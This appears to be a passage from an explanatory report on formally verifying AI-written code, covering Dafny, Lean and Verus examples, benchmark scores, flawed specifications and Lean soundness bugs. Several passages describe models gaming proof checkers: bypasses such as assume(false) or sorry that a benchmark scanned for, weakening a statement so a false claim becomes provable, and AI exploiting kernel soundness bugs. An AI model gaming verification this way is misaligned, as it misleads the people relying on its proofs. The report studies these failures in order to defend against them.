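NOVA's results give a rough idea of this multiplier. It found 1,280 flaws in packages that other software depends on, and 4,141 cases in which an application's code reached a vulnerable package, in the package collections it examined. Preventing one flaw would therefore have prevented about three of these exposures on average. NOVA confirmed 2,776 of the exposures by triggering the flaw from the application. A proof completed before release also avoids the wait for updates, which NOVA puts at an average of 55 days for an ordinary patch.

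But attackers reach the core through other code. OpenSSL's proved SHA-256 function, for example, did not prevent Heartbleed. Glue code, which connects verified parts to each other and to the rest of a program, is a frequent weak point. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Bhargavan replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), which sets out which parts of the code its proofs cover. He acknowledged that people had also found bugs in the specifications and unverified glue code of HACL*, an earlier verified library. The two sides disagree about how clearly Cryspen had described the limits of its proofs, but both report real bugs in products with a verified core.

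Developers would also find it hard to tell in advance which code belongs to the core. Few people would have included OpenSSH's experimental signature code, since it was switched off by default, yet strangers could reach it before logging in. Choosing code by importance alone would miss cases like this. Developers would have to trace what attackers can reach, and do so again as the program changes.

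Even foundational software still has large gaps in its proofs. A public contest has been adding proofs to the Rust standard library, which is part of nearly every Rust program. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that the contest's automatic tool still has to skip more than 9,600 generic functions, which work with many types of data. Contestants also haven't solved the challenges for some of the code that lets several parts of a program safely share data at the same time. The standard library is open and widely studied, so most other candidates for a verified core are probably further behind.

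The critical-core argument is still the best guide to where proofs should go first. Verifying a core takes far fewer proofs than verifying all new code, and AI has made that amount practical for cryptography and probably for other small, stable components with clear specifications. But a verified core does much less to prevent the flaws that AI-written code is adding. Coding agents mostly write applications and the code that connects existing libraries, and NOVA's findings in PHP, Java and Python were mainly broken access control, a mistake programmers make in that kind of code. For example, a web shop can use a verified encryption library and still show one customer another customer's orders.

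## How can an AI system generate code together with its proof?

Computer scientists worked out how to ship a program with its own proof long before language models could write either. In 1996, Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* proposed a way for an operating system to safely run a program from an untrusted source inside its kernel. The source would supply a proof that the program is safe, and the kernel would check the proof before running the program. A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* described the method in general terms.

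The recipient, or "code consumer", publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which memory a program may read. The "code producer" compiles the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the program and the proof together. The consumer then calculates a logical formula, called a verification condition, from the program it received. A valid proof of this formula guarantees that the program obeys the policy, so the consumer needs to check the proof only once, however many times it runs the program. Because the consumer calculates the formula itself, the producer can't substitute a valid proof about a different program. Tampering usually makes the check fail, and if an altered program still passes, it also obeys the policy.

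*Safe to execute verification of software*, a patent on the technique, notes that the consumer doesn't need to know who produced the code or how. This suits a language model, which may write a flawless program on one attempt and a dangerous one on the next. It also makes retrying safe. If a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of five, the probability that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is about 99%, and the failures use only computing time. With tests instead of proofs, every extra attempt would give a wrong program another chance to pass by luck.

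Necula's policies covered safety, such as correct use of memory, and a consumer could apply the same policy to every program it received. But someone who asks an AI system for payroll software also wants it to calculate salaries correctly, and proving that requires a specification written for that program.

### From a request to a checked program

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into the specification, the implementation and the proof artifacts, which never run but help the verifier confirm that the other two match. An AI system can produce all of these in a loop:

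1. A person describes in ordinary language what the program should do.
2. The person or a model turns the description into a formal specification.
3. Somebody checks the specification, by reading it or by trying it on examples. It should accept correct outputs and reject ones that the tester has deliberately altered.
4. The model writes the code and the proof.
5. The checker accepts the result or returns error messages.
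6. The model uses the messages to revise the code, the proof or both, and submits them again until they pass or the budget runs out.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, ran steps 4 to 6 on thousands of tasks and allowed five attempts at most of them. "Vericoding" is their word for generating verified code from a formal specification. Before each run of the checker, a script searched the model's answer for ways to bypass it, such as `assume(false)`, which makes a verifier accept everything that follows, and `sorry`, which stands for a missing proof in Lean. The models couldn't edit the specification. The researchers also guarded against a model opening a comment in one block of its answer and closing it in a later one to hide any specification in between, but no model tried this.

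Later systems let the model experiment more. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe Rust-Prover, a tool from their company, Asymptotic. An agent gets three hours and up to 40 official checks for each theorem, and between checks it can run Lean on scratch copies any number of times. The official check requires the theorem to match the original byte for byte and allows no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. The system then checks every accepted proof again in a clean copy of the project.

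People are still needed mainly for the specification. Pant (2026), who leads verification teams at Amazon's cloud division AWS, says in the talk *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof". In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) suggests a shortcut in which a person and a model write a simple program that is slow but obviously correct, and the model then writes a fast version and proves the two equivalent. The slow program serves as the specification, and a programmer can read and run it without knowing formal logic. De Moura created Lean and has an interest in its success, but the technique also works in other verified languages.

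Hard proofs have also required human help. Slides from Lean's developers describe how Ilya Sergey used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify the rules that prevent memory errors in Move, a language for blockchain programs. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies, though newer models probably need less help. The project took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

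### A bounded copy in Dafny

Heartbleed came from copying more bytes than a message contained, so a copy routine is a good example. The request is to copy the first *n* numbers from one array to another. In Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications, the result could look like this:

```dafny
method Copy(src: array<int>, dst: array<int>, n: nat)
  requires n <= src.Length && n <= dst.Length
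  modifies dst
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> dst[k] == src[k]
{
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> dst[k] == src[k]
  {
    dst[i] := src[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which must be true whenever the program calls `Copy`. Here, both arrays must have room for *n* numbers. The `modifies` line allows the method to change `dst` and no other existing array. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which the method guarantees when it finishes. In this case, it guarantees that the first *n* numbers in `dst` equal the first *n* in `src`.

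The two `invariant` lines are part of the proof. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Dafny proves the invariants by induction, because *n* could be any size and it can't check each pass separately. It proves that they hold at the start and that if they hold before a pass, they still hold after it.

Suppose a model writes `while i <= n` by mistake, so the loop runs once too often. The table shows what Dafny has to prove for each version.

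| What Dafny must prove | With `i < n` | With `i <= n` |
|---|---|---|
| The invariants hold before the loop | True, since `i` is 0 and there is nothing to compare yet | True for the same reason |
| `src[i]` and `dst[i]` exist | True, since `i < n` and `n` is at most each length | **Fails**, since `i` can equal `n`, and `n` can equal the length |
| One pass preserves the invariants | True, since `i < n` gives `i + 1 <= n` | **Fails**, since `i` can go from `n` to `n + 1` |
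| The postcondition holds after the loop | True, since `i` now equals `n` | Follows only because `i > n` contradicts the invariant |

The second row shows the failure that matters for security. Dafny has to prove `i < src.Length` from `i <= n` and `n <= src.Length`. If the array has four elements and *n* is 4, the faulty loop reaches `i = 4`, but the positions run from 0 to 3. The verifier reports the line and the condition it couldn't prove, and the model can repair the loop by changing `<=` back to `<`.

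A check can fail even when the code is correct. If the model deleted the second invariant from the correct version, the program would still work, but Dafny could no longer prove the postcondition. After a failure, the model has to work out whether the code or the proof needs repair. Finding good invariants is the inventive part of such proofs, and an automatic solver does the arithmetic.

The example also shows why the model must not edit the specification. The model could keep the faulty loop, change the precondition to require `n` to be less than both lengths, and loosen the first invariant to `i <= n + 1`. The code would then pass verification, but the method would copy one number too many, and nobody could call it with `n` equal to an array's length.

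The precondition makes the caller responsible for the length. If the heartbeat code had used a method like this, with the sender's stated length as *n*, the verifier would have rejected the call until somebody added the missing check.

### What each route guarantees about the code that runs

Developers can connect a proof to the running program in different ways. They can write the whole program in a verified language, annotate code in a mainstream language, translate existing code into a proof language, or test that code against a verified model.

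| Route | What people or models write | What runs | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Code, specification and hints in Dafny | Dafny's translation into a language such as C# or Java | All inputs, if the verifier and translator are correct |
| SPARK | A restricted form of the language Ada, with contracts | The same Ada code, compiled | All inputs, for the properties the team chose to prove |
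| Lean | Code and proofs in Lean | Compiled Lean code | All inputs, if the compiler and runtime are correct |
| Verus | Rust with annotations | The same Rust without the annotations | All inputs, if Verus and the Rust compiler are correct |
| Aeneas | Rust, with separate proofs in Lean | The original Rust | All inputs, if the translation into Lean is faithful |
| Cedar | A Rust program and a Lean model of it | The Rust program | All inputs for the model, but only tested inputs for the Rust |

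In every row but the last, the proof covers all inputs that satisfy the preconditions. SPARK lets a team choose how much to prove, from the absence of crashes to the program's complete behaviour.

Dafny and Verus send proof obligations to an automatic solver, whereas Lean requires an explicit proof and checks every step. Serbanuta and colleagues point out that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, while a successful Verus check is a solver result that nobody can recheck outside Verus. De Moura said in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that two of Lean's checkers are themselves verified.

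Lean can also build guarantees into the type of a value. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's account of writing a decompressor in Lean, gives the example of a function that reads *n* bytes and returns an array whose type guarantees that it has exactly *n* elements. When other code takes the first element, Lean requires a proof that the array isn't empty. In most languages, the programmer would assume this or the program would check it while running.

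Aeneas lets a team keep its production code in Rust by translating each function into Lean. Lean functions can't change data in place, so a Rust function that modifies its argument becomes a Lean function that takes the old value and returns a new one. This is sound because Rust's rules prevent any other part of the program from accessing the value while the function is modifying it. A loop becomes a function that calls itself, and arithmetic that would overflow returns an error.

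One of Rust-Prover's tasks shows what a proof about such a translation looks like. The program reverses the digits of a number by moving them one at a time from `cur` to `res`. For 123, the pair (`cur`, `res`) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). Claude Opus 5.5 proved the program correct using the invariant that finishing the reversal from any of these pairs gives the same answer. It took about two minutes and three official checks, and wrote about 150 lines of Lean. The benchmark's own Verus proof, which the agent hadn't seen, uses essentially the same invariant.

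According to Lean's website, Aeneas works on existing Rust code without changes. Serbanuta and colleagues used it to translate 1,007 Rust programs into Lean, but had to rewrite the code or part of the specification for 27 of them. For example, they replaced hash maps, a common way to look things up quickly, with simple lists. They also ran 105 of the Lean translations on 19,555 test cases, and the output always matched that of the Rust programs.

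Microsoft uses Aeneas for its cryptographic library SymCrypt. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (July 2026) reports complete proofs for the Rust versions of ML-KEM and of SHA-3, a standard for computing fingerprints of data. Both implementations are in test builds of Windows. People review the formal version of each standard and the main properties, and AI agents write the proofs.

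Cedar, AWS's language for rules about who may do what, offers a weaker guarantee for the running code. Its developers proved properties of a Lean model, for example that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. According to Pant, they feed about 100 million random inputs to the Rust program and the model every night, and release a version only if the two agree. *Mysterious quote suggests that Lean is faster than Rust* (Butterley, 2025) cites a post about Cedar that gives 5 microseconds per test for the Lean model and 7 for the Rust program. At those speeds, a night's tests need about 20 minutes of processor time.

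The chance that this testing catches a disagreement between the program and the model depends on how rare the disagreement is. If one random input in a billion triggered it, a night of testing would have about a 10% chance of catching it, and a month about 95%. If only one particular 64-bit number triggered it, tests that chose such numbers at random would almost certainly never find it. Testing a program against a model is much better than ordinary testing, because the model supplies the right answer for any input, but it isn't a proof about the Rust code.

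### How often do models succeed?

Benchmarks of verified code differ in how much of the work they leave to the model. *P³* (2026), which proposes planning a program and its proof together, sorts them into three kinds. Some supply the specification and the code and ask only for a proof, some supply only the specification, and some supply only a description in ordinary language. A high score on the first kind doesn't show that a model can turn a request into verified software.

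The benchmark from Bursuc and colleagues is the largest, with 12,504 specifications. Their main results are 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, but they counted a task as solved if at least one of nine models solved it. With five attempts per model, most tasks could be attempted up to 45 times. The table instead gives scores for the best single model and adds newer results.

| Test | What the model wrote | Tasks | Best single model |
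|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding in Dafny, 2025 | Code and proof | 2,334 | 67.5% |
| Vericoding in Verus, 2025 | Code and proof | 2,166 | 30.9% |
| Vericoding in Lean, 2025 | Code and proof | 2,361 | 17.9% |
| DafnyBench, 2025 | Proof | 782 | 89.2% |
| VeriContest, one attempt, May 2026 | Proof | 946 | 13.95% |
| VeriContest with Rust-Prover, October 2026 | Proof | 1,007 | 100% |

In 2025, models' success rates differed widely between languages, even on similar problems. GPT-5 solved 76% of the tasks from the VERINA benchmark in Dafny, 31% in Verus and 14% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics and had seen little Verus code. Verus proofs also have to handle issues like overflow, which Dafny's unlimited integers avoid.

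VERINA (2025), with 189 Lean tasks, and CLEVER, with 161, ask models to write the specification as well as the code and proof. Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications instead, and the best models still solved only 15.3% of VERINA and 3.7% of CLEVER.

Poor specifications probably explain little of the low scores in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) rates 423 of the benchmark's Lean tasks as high-quality, including all those from VERINA. It leaves out groups of tasks whose specifications were translated automatically from documentation or Python code, or came partly from GitHub. GPT-5's 2025 scores on the 423 tasks work out to about 22%, only slightly above its 17.9% on all the Lean tasks.

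Scores on VeriContest, a set of programming-contest problems in Rust, depend heavily on how models are tested. In the benchmark's original results, as reported by Serbanuta and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had the best score on every task. On its first attempt, it wrote correct code for 92.18% of problems, correct specifications for 48.31% and acceptable Verus proofs for 13.95%. When it had to produce all three from a description, it succeeded on 5.29%.

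Five months later, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,007 problems with Rust-Prover. This required proving 1,325 theorems, which three agents working in parallel did in about 35 hours for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and 71% of the proofs passed their first official check. Cheaper models were nearly as capable. When GPT-6 Luna, a small model, tried every theorem first and Opus took over only where Luna failed, the recorded cost fell to $643.

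These results aren't directly comparable with the original 13.95%, because Opus is a newer model, wrote its proofs in Lean and could try repeatedly. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also tested Opus on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest published proofs and allowing up to ten attempts at each. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 in total. Opus may have seen the published Verus proofs during training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed for it to be trained on.

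For short programs with a supplied specification, writing the proof is no longer the main obstacle. Multiplying GPT-5.5's three separate scores gives about 6%, close to its 5.29% for the whole job. If proofs now almost always succeed, the same multiplication gives about 45%, with most of the failures due to wrong specifications. This is only a rough estimate, because a newer model with several attempts would probably write better specifications too, and Serbanuta and colleagues didn't retest specification writing.

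The tasks are also small, with most solutions in the vericoding benchmark under 100 lines. Models failed more often when their solutions were longer, while the length of the specification predicted difficulty much less well. Some successes were less meaningful than they seemed because the specifications were flawed. In a sample that Bursuc and colleagues checked by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

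### A compression library with a proof

The best-known full-size example is lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib, the C library that many programs use to compress data. Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, set up the experiment using Claude without special training or tools for proofs. According to de Moura, Claude wrote a readable version of the compression format in Lean, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and proved its main properties as theorems. It then began writing a faster version, with a proof that it matched the original.

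The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original, at every compression level. In February 2026, it covered data smaller than 1 gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes), a limit that de Moura attributes to the way Claude built the proof. By June, according to the slides from Lean's developers, users could choose the maximum output size instead, and the theorem applied to any data that fit within it.

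This theorem would also hold for a program that stored data without compressing it, so lean-zip relies on tests to show that it shrinks files and remains compatible with other software.

De Moura says the agents worked with minimal human guidance. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* puts the number of agents at ten, and Pant reports that they produced 32,000 lines of proof in about a week. At seL4's rate of about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, one person would have needed more than three years. Lines in the two proof languages aren't equivalent, but that can't explain such a large difference in time.

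Senjak (2018) had already proved this theorem, that a decompressor for the same format reverses a compressor, in a doctoral thesis using Coq (now called Rocq). Senjak also described difficulties with the verified programs' memory use and running time.

Lean-zip has done better on speed. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, reports a benchmark in which lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version. It used more memory, and other highly optimised libraries were still faster. Agents made most of the improvements by repeatedly changing the code and rechecking the proof. They could try risky optimisations without a person reading every change, because Lean would reject any version that broke the round trip.

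An outside test reported in a kirancodes.me post supports the claim that the proved code is safe. Claude attacked lean-zip with more than 105 million fuzzing runs, which found no memory errors in the proved code but did find flaws in parts that the proofs didn't cover. However, lean-zip protects only programs that switch to it from the C library.

### Is it cheaper to design for proof?

In principle, writing code and its proof together should take less work than adding a proof later. A programmer who writes a loop usually knows why it works and may be able to record the reason as an invariant in a single line. Someone verifying the loop years later has to work out that reason from the code. A model that writes both can also abandon a design that turns out to be hard to prove correct, which someone adding a proof later often can't do without changing software that others already use.

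ImperialViolet gives a small example. Its author had written a function that builds a decoding table and wanted to prove four properties of it, such as that every entry leads to a valid next position. Several language models could prove them in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. But they first had to rewrite parts of the function, because the original changed variables step by step, which is harder to reason about in Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues similarly had to adapt 27 programs.

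Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much effort designing code for proof saves. A fair experiment would have the same model build the same programs twice, once designing for proof from the start and once adding proofs afterwards, and compare the total effort. The closest existing figures seem to favour adding proofs afterwards, but the code supplied to the model was already designed for proof. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89.2% of DafnyBench when it received the code and had to supply the proof, but only 67.0% of tasks from the same source when it had to write both. DafnyBench consists of programs that people had already written in Dafny, a language built for verification.

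Designing code to be easy to prove would save little money on small programs like those in VeriContest. Opus 5.5 proved existing solutions there for an average of $1.78 per problem, so even a design that made the proof free would have saved only that much. Any large savings must come from bigger systems. The developers of seL4 planned their kernel for verification from the start, yet ImperialViolet notes that they spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. People wrote those proofs by hand, so the ratio may be very different for AI agents.

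Designing for proof also has drawbacks. ImperialViolet's decompressor ran ten times slower than the standard one, though lean-zip's results suggest that further optimisation could close much of such a gap. When a function's type includes detailed guarantees, changing one of them can force edits in all the code that relies on it. ImperialViolet warns that proof effort might grow too quickly in larger systems for even current models to keep up.

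## What does a proof leave unprotected?

A program can pass a proof checker and still be insecure, often because its specification left something out. Suppose somebody wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that the output must be in order. Dafny would accept this program:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
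{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires that no number in the output `b` is larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no numbers to compare, so the proof succeeds. Requiring the output to be as long as the input wouldn't be enough, because the program could return [0, 0, 0] for [3, 1, 3]. If the output also had to contain the same values as the input, [1, 1, 3] would still pass. Adding `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)` fixes this by requiring every number to occur equally often in both lists, so the only acceptable output is [1, 3, 3].

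A specification can easily leave out a requirement. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on stating precisely what software should do, includes a sample test for a sorting function that checks only the order of the output, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

In an access rule, the same kind of gap is a vulnerability. Suppose a company employs managers, ordinary employees and contractors, and only managers may read the payroll:

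```dafny
datatype Role = Manager | Employee | Contractor

method MayReadPayroll(role: Role) returns (allowed: bool)
  ensures role == Manager ==> allowed
  ensures role == Employee ==> !allowed
{
  allowed := role != Employee;
}
```

Whoever wrote this specification forgot the contractors, so Dafny accepts code that shows them everyone's salary. Replacing both `ensures` lines with `ensures allowed <==> role == Manager` fixes the problem and keeps out any role the company adds later.

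*LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* describes a real access rule written by AI for a project that shares data about security threats. The rule permits an import if the policy allows unsigned data or if the data is signed. The specification asserts that an import is forbidden when neither condition is true. This follows logically from the rule's definition, so checking it reveals nothing about the system. The rule also checks only a yes-or-no field called `signed`, not the signatures themselves.

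An experiment with old bugs shows that trying to prove code correct exposes more bugs when the right rule is known. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 look for 21 known logic bugs by trying to prove informally that the code was correct. The model found all 21 when the researchers told it which rule the code was supposed to follow, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. It may have remembered some of the bugs from its training data, but that would have helped it in both versions of the test.

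### How often are AI-written specifications wrong?

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can turn a description in ordinary language into a correct specification. They had each model write a precondition and a postcondition in Verus for each of 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. They then converted each specification into a program that could check concrete examples. A correct specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Some examples came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's solutions.

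The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every example for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51% to 58%, and open models for 21% to 26%. Models often failed to specify problems that they could solve correctly in code. These scores are from May 2026, so newer models probably do better. But contest problems have unusually exact descriptions, which may make them easier to specify. Adding more test examples also steadily lowered the scores, so some of the specifications that passed may be wrong.

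A postcondition that accepts wrong outputs is dangerous because the checker can approve a faulty program. If it instead rejects correct outputs, a correct program fails the check, which wastes time but doesn't create a vulnerability. A precondition is dangerous when it is too strict, because the proof then covers fewer inputs than the user expects, and an attacker can send the inputs it leaves out.

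*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example with both dangerous errors. A Java method swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The model's postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter becomes some capital letter, so a method that turned every lowercase letter into Q would satisfy it. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the method is supposed to handle, but the verifier reported no errors.

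Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, looked at what happens after a verifier accepts a specification. Five models wrote contracts and proofs for 762 Rust functions, using several methods, which produced 13,716 files. The researchers tested the contracts in three ways:

- They checked whether the precondition was impossible to satisfy or the postcondition was always true.
- They tried the contract on examples of correct and incorrect behaviour.
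- They tried to prove that it was equivalent to a reference contract.

Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three. In one failure, a function was supposed to return the shortest list from a collection, but the contract specified only the length of the result and didn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9] and still satisfy the contract.

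The other 57.7% were not necessarily defective, because a failed attempt to prove two contracts equivalent doesn't establish that they differ. In 84.1% of the files that this comparison flagged, at least one failed check was of the kind that fails when the model's contract guarantees more than the reference, which is harmless if the code meets the guarantee. Wang and colleagues also found likely defects in 36 of the 61 suspicious references they reviewed. Repairing one reference made it equivalent to 10 of the 11 contracts that had failed against it. The examples, which ruled out 23.6% of the accepted files, are better evidence of real errors, although the researchers used the references to label the examples too.

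Models do worse when they have to describe a whole system. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a test in which Claude had to model Etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep several computers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real system. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, but the results come from other researchers.

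### When one model writes everything

If the same model writes the specification, the code and the proof, one misunderstanding can affect all three. Suppose any author misreads a requirement 10% of the time. If separate authors write the specification and the code, and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong at most 1% of the time. In most other cases, a faulty program fails its proof and somebody notices. If one model bases both on the same reading, both are wrong 10% of the time, and the checker only confirms that they agree.

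Rewarding a model for finished proofs also gives it an incentive to change the statement instead of finding the bug. Tolmach and Klaus describe an example from mathematics in which researchers gave a model the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" to translate into Lean. The correct answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's translation made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem. Similarly, if no caller can meet a program's precondition, every guarantee becomes provable.

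One remedy is to have somebody else write the specification without seeing the code, and to stop the model from editing it. This can reveal mistakes in both the specification and the code, as when Wang and colleagues found errors in their references through comparisons. A second model can also review the specification, but Agarwal and colleagues found that a model acting as judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that their examples caught.

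Another remedy is to test the specification. For the sorting function, a tester could pair the input [3, 1] with an empty output and see whether the specification rejects it. The tester can also put a known bug into the code and check that the proof no longer works. Google DeepMind did this in November 2026 with AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that proved security properties of the compiled cryptographic code in Signal's library. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved each altered version insecure. That is good evidence that the specification covers those two bugs, but this kind of test can't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of.

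People can also read only the theorem statements and leave the proofs to the checker. In the Signal project, experts reviewed every specification. But a short statement may depend on many definitions. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The proof's final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most important ones.

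Reading the statement can also show that the code proves the wrong theorem. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers, and Xena estimates that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked Lean code could easily assume so.

### Bugs underneath the proof

Even a perfect specification relies on the trusted base, and two bugs in Lean in 2026 show how that base can fail. The first was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. kirancodes.me describes how Claude found it while fuzzing lean-zip, the verified compression library.

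The runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes to store an array of *n* bytes. On a 64-bit computer, results wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime would reserve only 23 bytes, and the program could then write far past the end of them. An attacker could trigger this with a 156-byte ZIP file that stated a false length for its contents. The C code that models wrote for *Broken by Default* contains the same arithmetic mistake. As with Heartbleed, the program used a length supplied by an outsider without checking it.

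The theorems about lean-zip were all true, but they describe Lean's mathematical version of arrays, in which memory can't run out or overflow. The C++ code underneath didn't match that version. The bug affected every release of Lean 4 up to that point, and so potentially any program that used the same kind of array. A fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared. The fuzzing also found a flaw in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which no theorems covered. A false length could crash the program by making it request too much memory.

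The second bug was more serious for the logic because it was in Lean's kernel, the core that checks proofs. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. De Moura explained in his August post-mortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that the disproof was invalid and exploited a kernel bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, the statement that is never true. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

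The bug involved nested inductive types, which are data types that appear inside another type in their own definition, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, the kernel handled such types incompletely when they had a parameter that didn't affect the data, and a proof could use this to bypass the kernel's checks. In this case, the kernel did accept a false theorem. Since anything follows from `False`, a dishonest author could have used the bug to "prove" that any program was secure.

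Openwall (2026) reports that nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the disproof. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but Kumar's proof exploited a separate bug in nanoda. Two independent checkers therefore protect well against accidents, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake on a proof written in good faith, but they protect less well against someone who deliberately looks for a flaw in each.

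An honest proof is very unlikely to trigger the kernel bug. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* explains that an attacker has to get the victim to run a specially written program inside Lean, for example by importing a malicious package, and rates the severity at 6.8 out of 10. But a model that tries thousands of ways to get a proof accepted may be more likely to trigger the bug than an honest author. Openwall quotes de Moura as saying, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

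AI is also good at finding these bugs so that people can fix them. The notes for a Lean release six days earlier credit Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding another kernel bug that could make a false theorem pass. That bug didn't affect comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted authors. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that within a year, an incorrect Lean "proof" will survive examination by both people and AI.

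### What specifications usually leave out

Some attacks don't break any rule in the specification. For example, a function might compare a guess with a stored password one character at a time and stop at the first difference. It correctly returns true when the two are equal and false otherwise. But a guess with more correct characters at the start takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker who can measure the time can work out the password one character at a time. For eight lowercase letters, this takes at most 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion. A specification can prevent such timing leaks by requiring that running time doesn't depend on secret data, but somebody has to add that requirement separately.

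Proofs also commonly leave out hardware. Shimizu (2026), in *【PHPはオワコン】AIが書いたコードをなぜ信用できるのか？*, describes building an experimental web server on the verified seL4 kernel and lists what remains unproved, including resistance to timing attacks and safety on real machines. If a hardware fault flips a bit in memory, the program may do something that the proof rules out.

A proof about code doesn't cover configuration and credentials, which come from the people who run the software. Cedar's proofs show that its engine applies a company's access rules correctly, but the engine will also correctly apply a rule that gives everyone access by mistake. A verified server will let in a thief who has found a valid password in a public repository. Proofs don't prevent user error either. Even the best encryption won't protect a confidential message sent to the wrong person.

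Less obviously, a dependency can undermine a proof when each operation is correct but the code that combines them is insecure. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports, among other flaws, a missing check in a Cryspen library that Signal's cryptographic code depends on. An attacker could send a specially chosen public key that made the shared secret zero, and could then predict the encryption keys. A proof that the multiplication used to compute the secret is correct wouldn't reveal the missing check, because zero is the right answer for that key.

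### Which flaws in AI-written code would a proof have caught?

Only some of the weaknesses that testers find most often in AI-written code are among these omissions. A proof could catch most of the weaknesses, but usually only if its specification covers more than memory safety and the absence of crashes.

| Weakness | Would a proof of memory safety and no crashes catch it? | What else would the specification have to require? |
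|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Yes | Nothing |
| Integer overflow | Yes, if it leads to a crash or a memory error | For other cases, that results stay within range |
| SQL and command injection | No | User input can't become part of a command |
| Cross-site scripting and log injection | No | The program makes user input harmless before displaying or recording it |
| Weak cryptography | No | The program uses only approved algorithms |
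| Broken access control | No | A complete list of who may do what |
| Passwords and keys in the code | No | A ban on secrets in source code, which a scanner can check more easily |
| Search patterns that an attacker can make very slow | No | A limit on running time |

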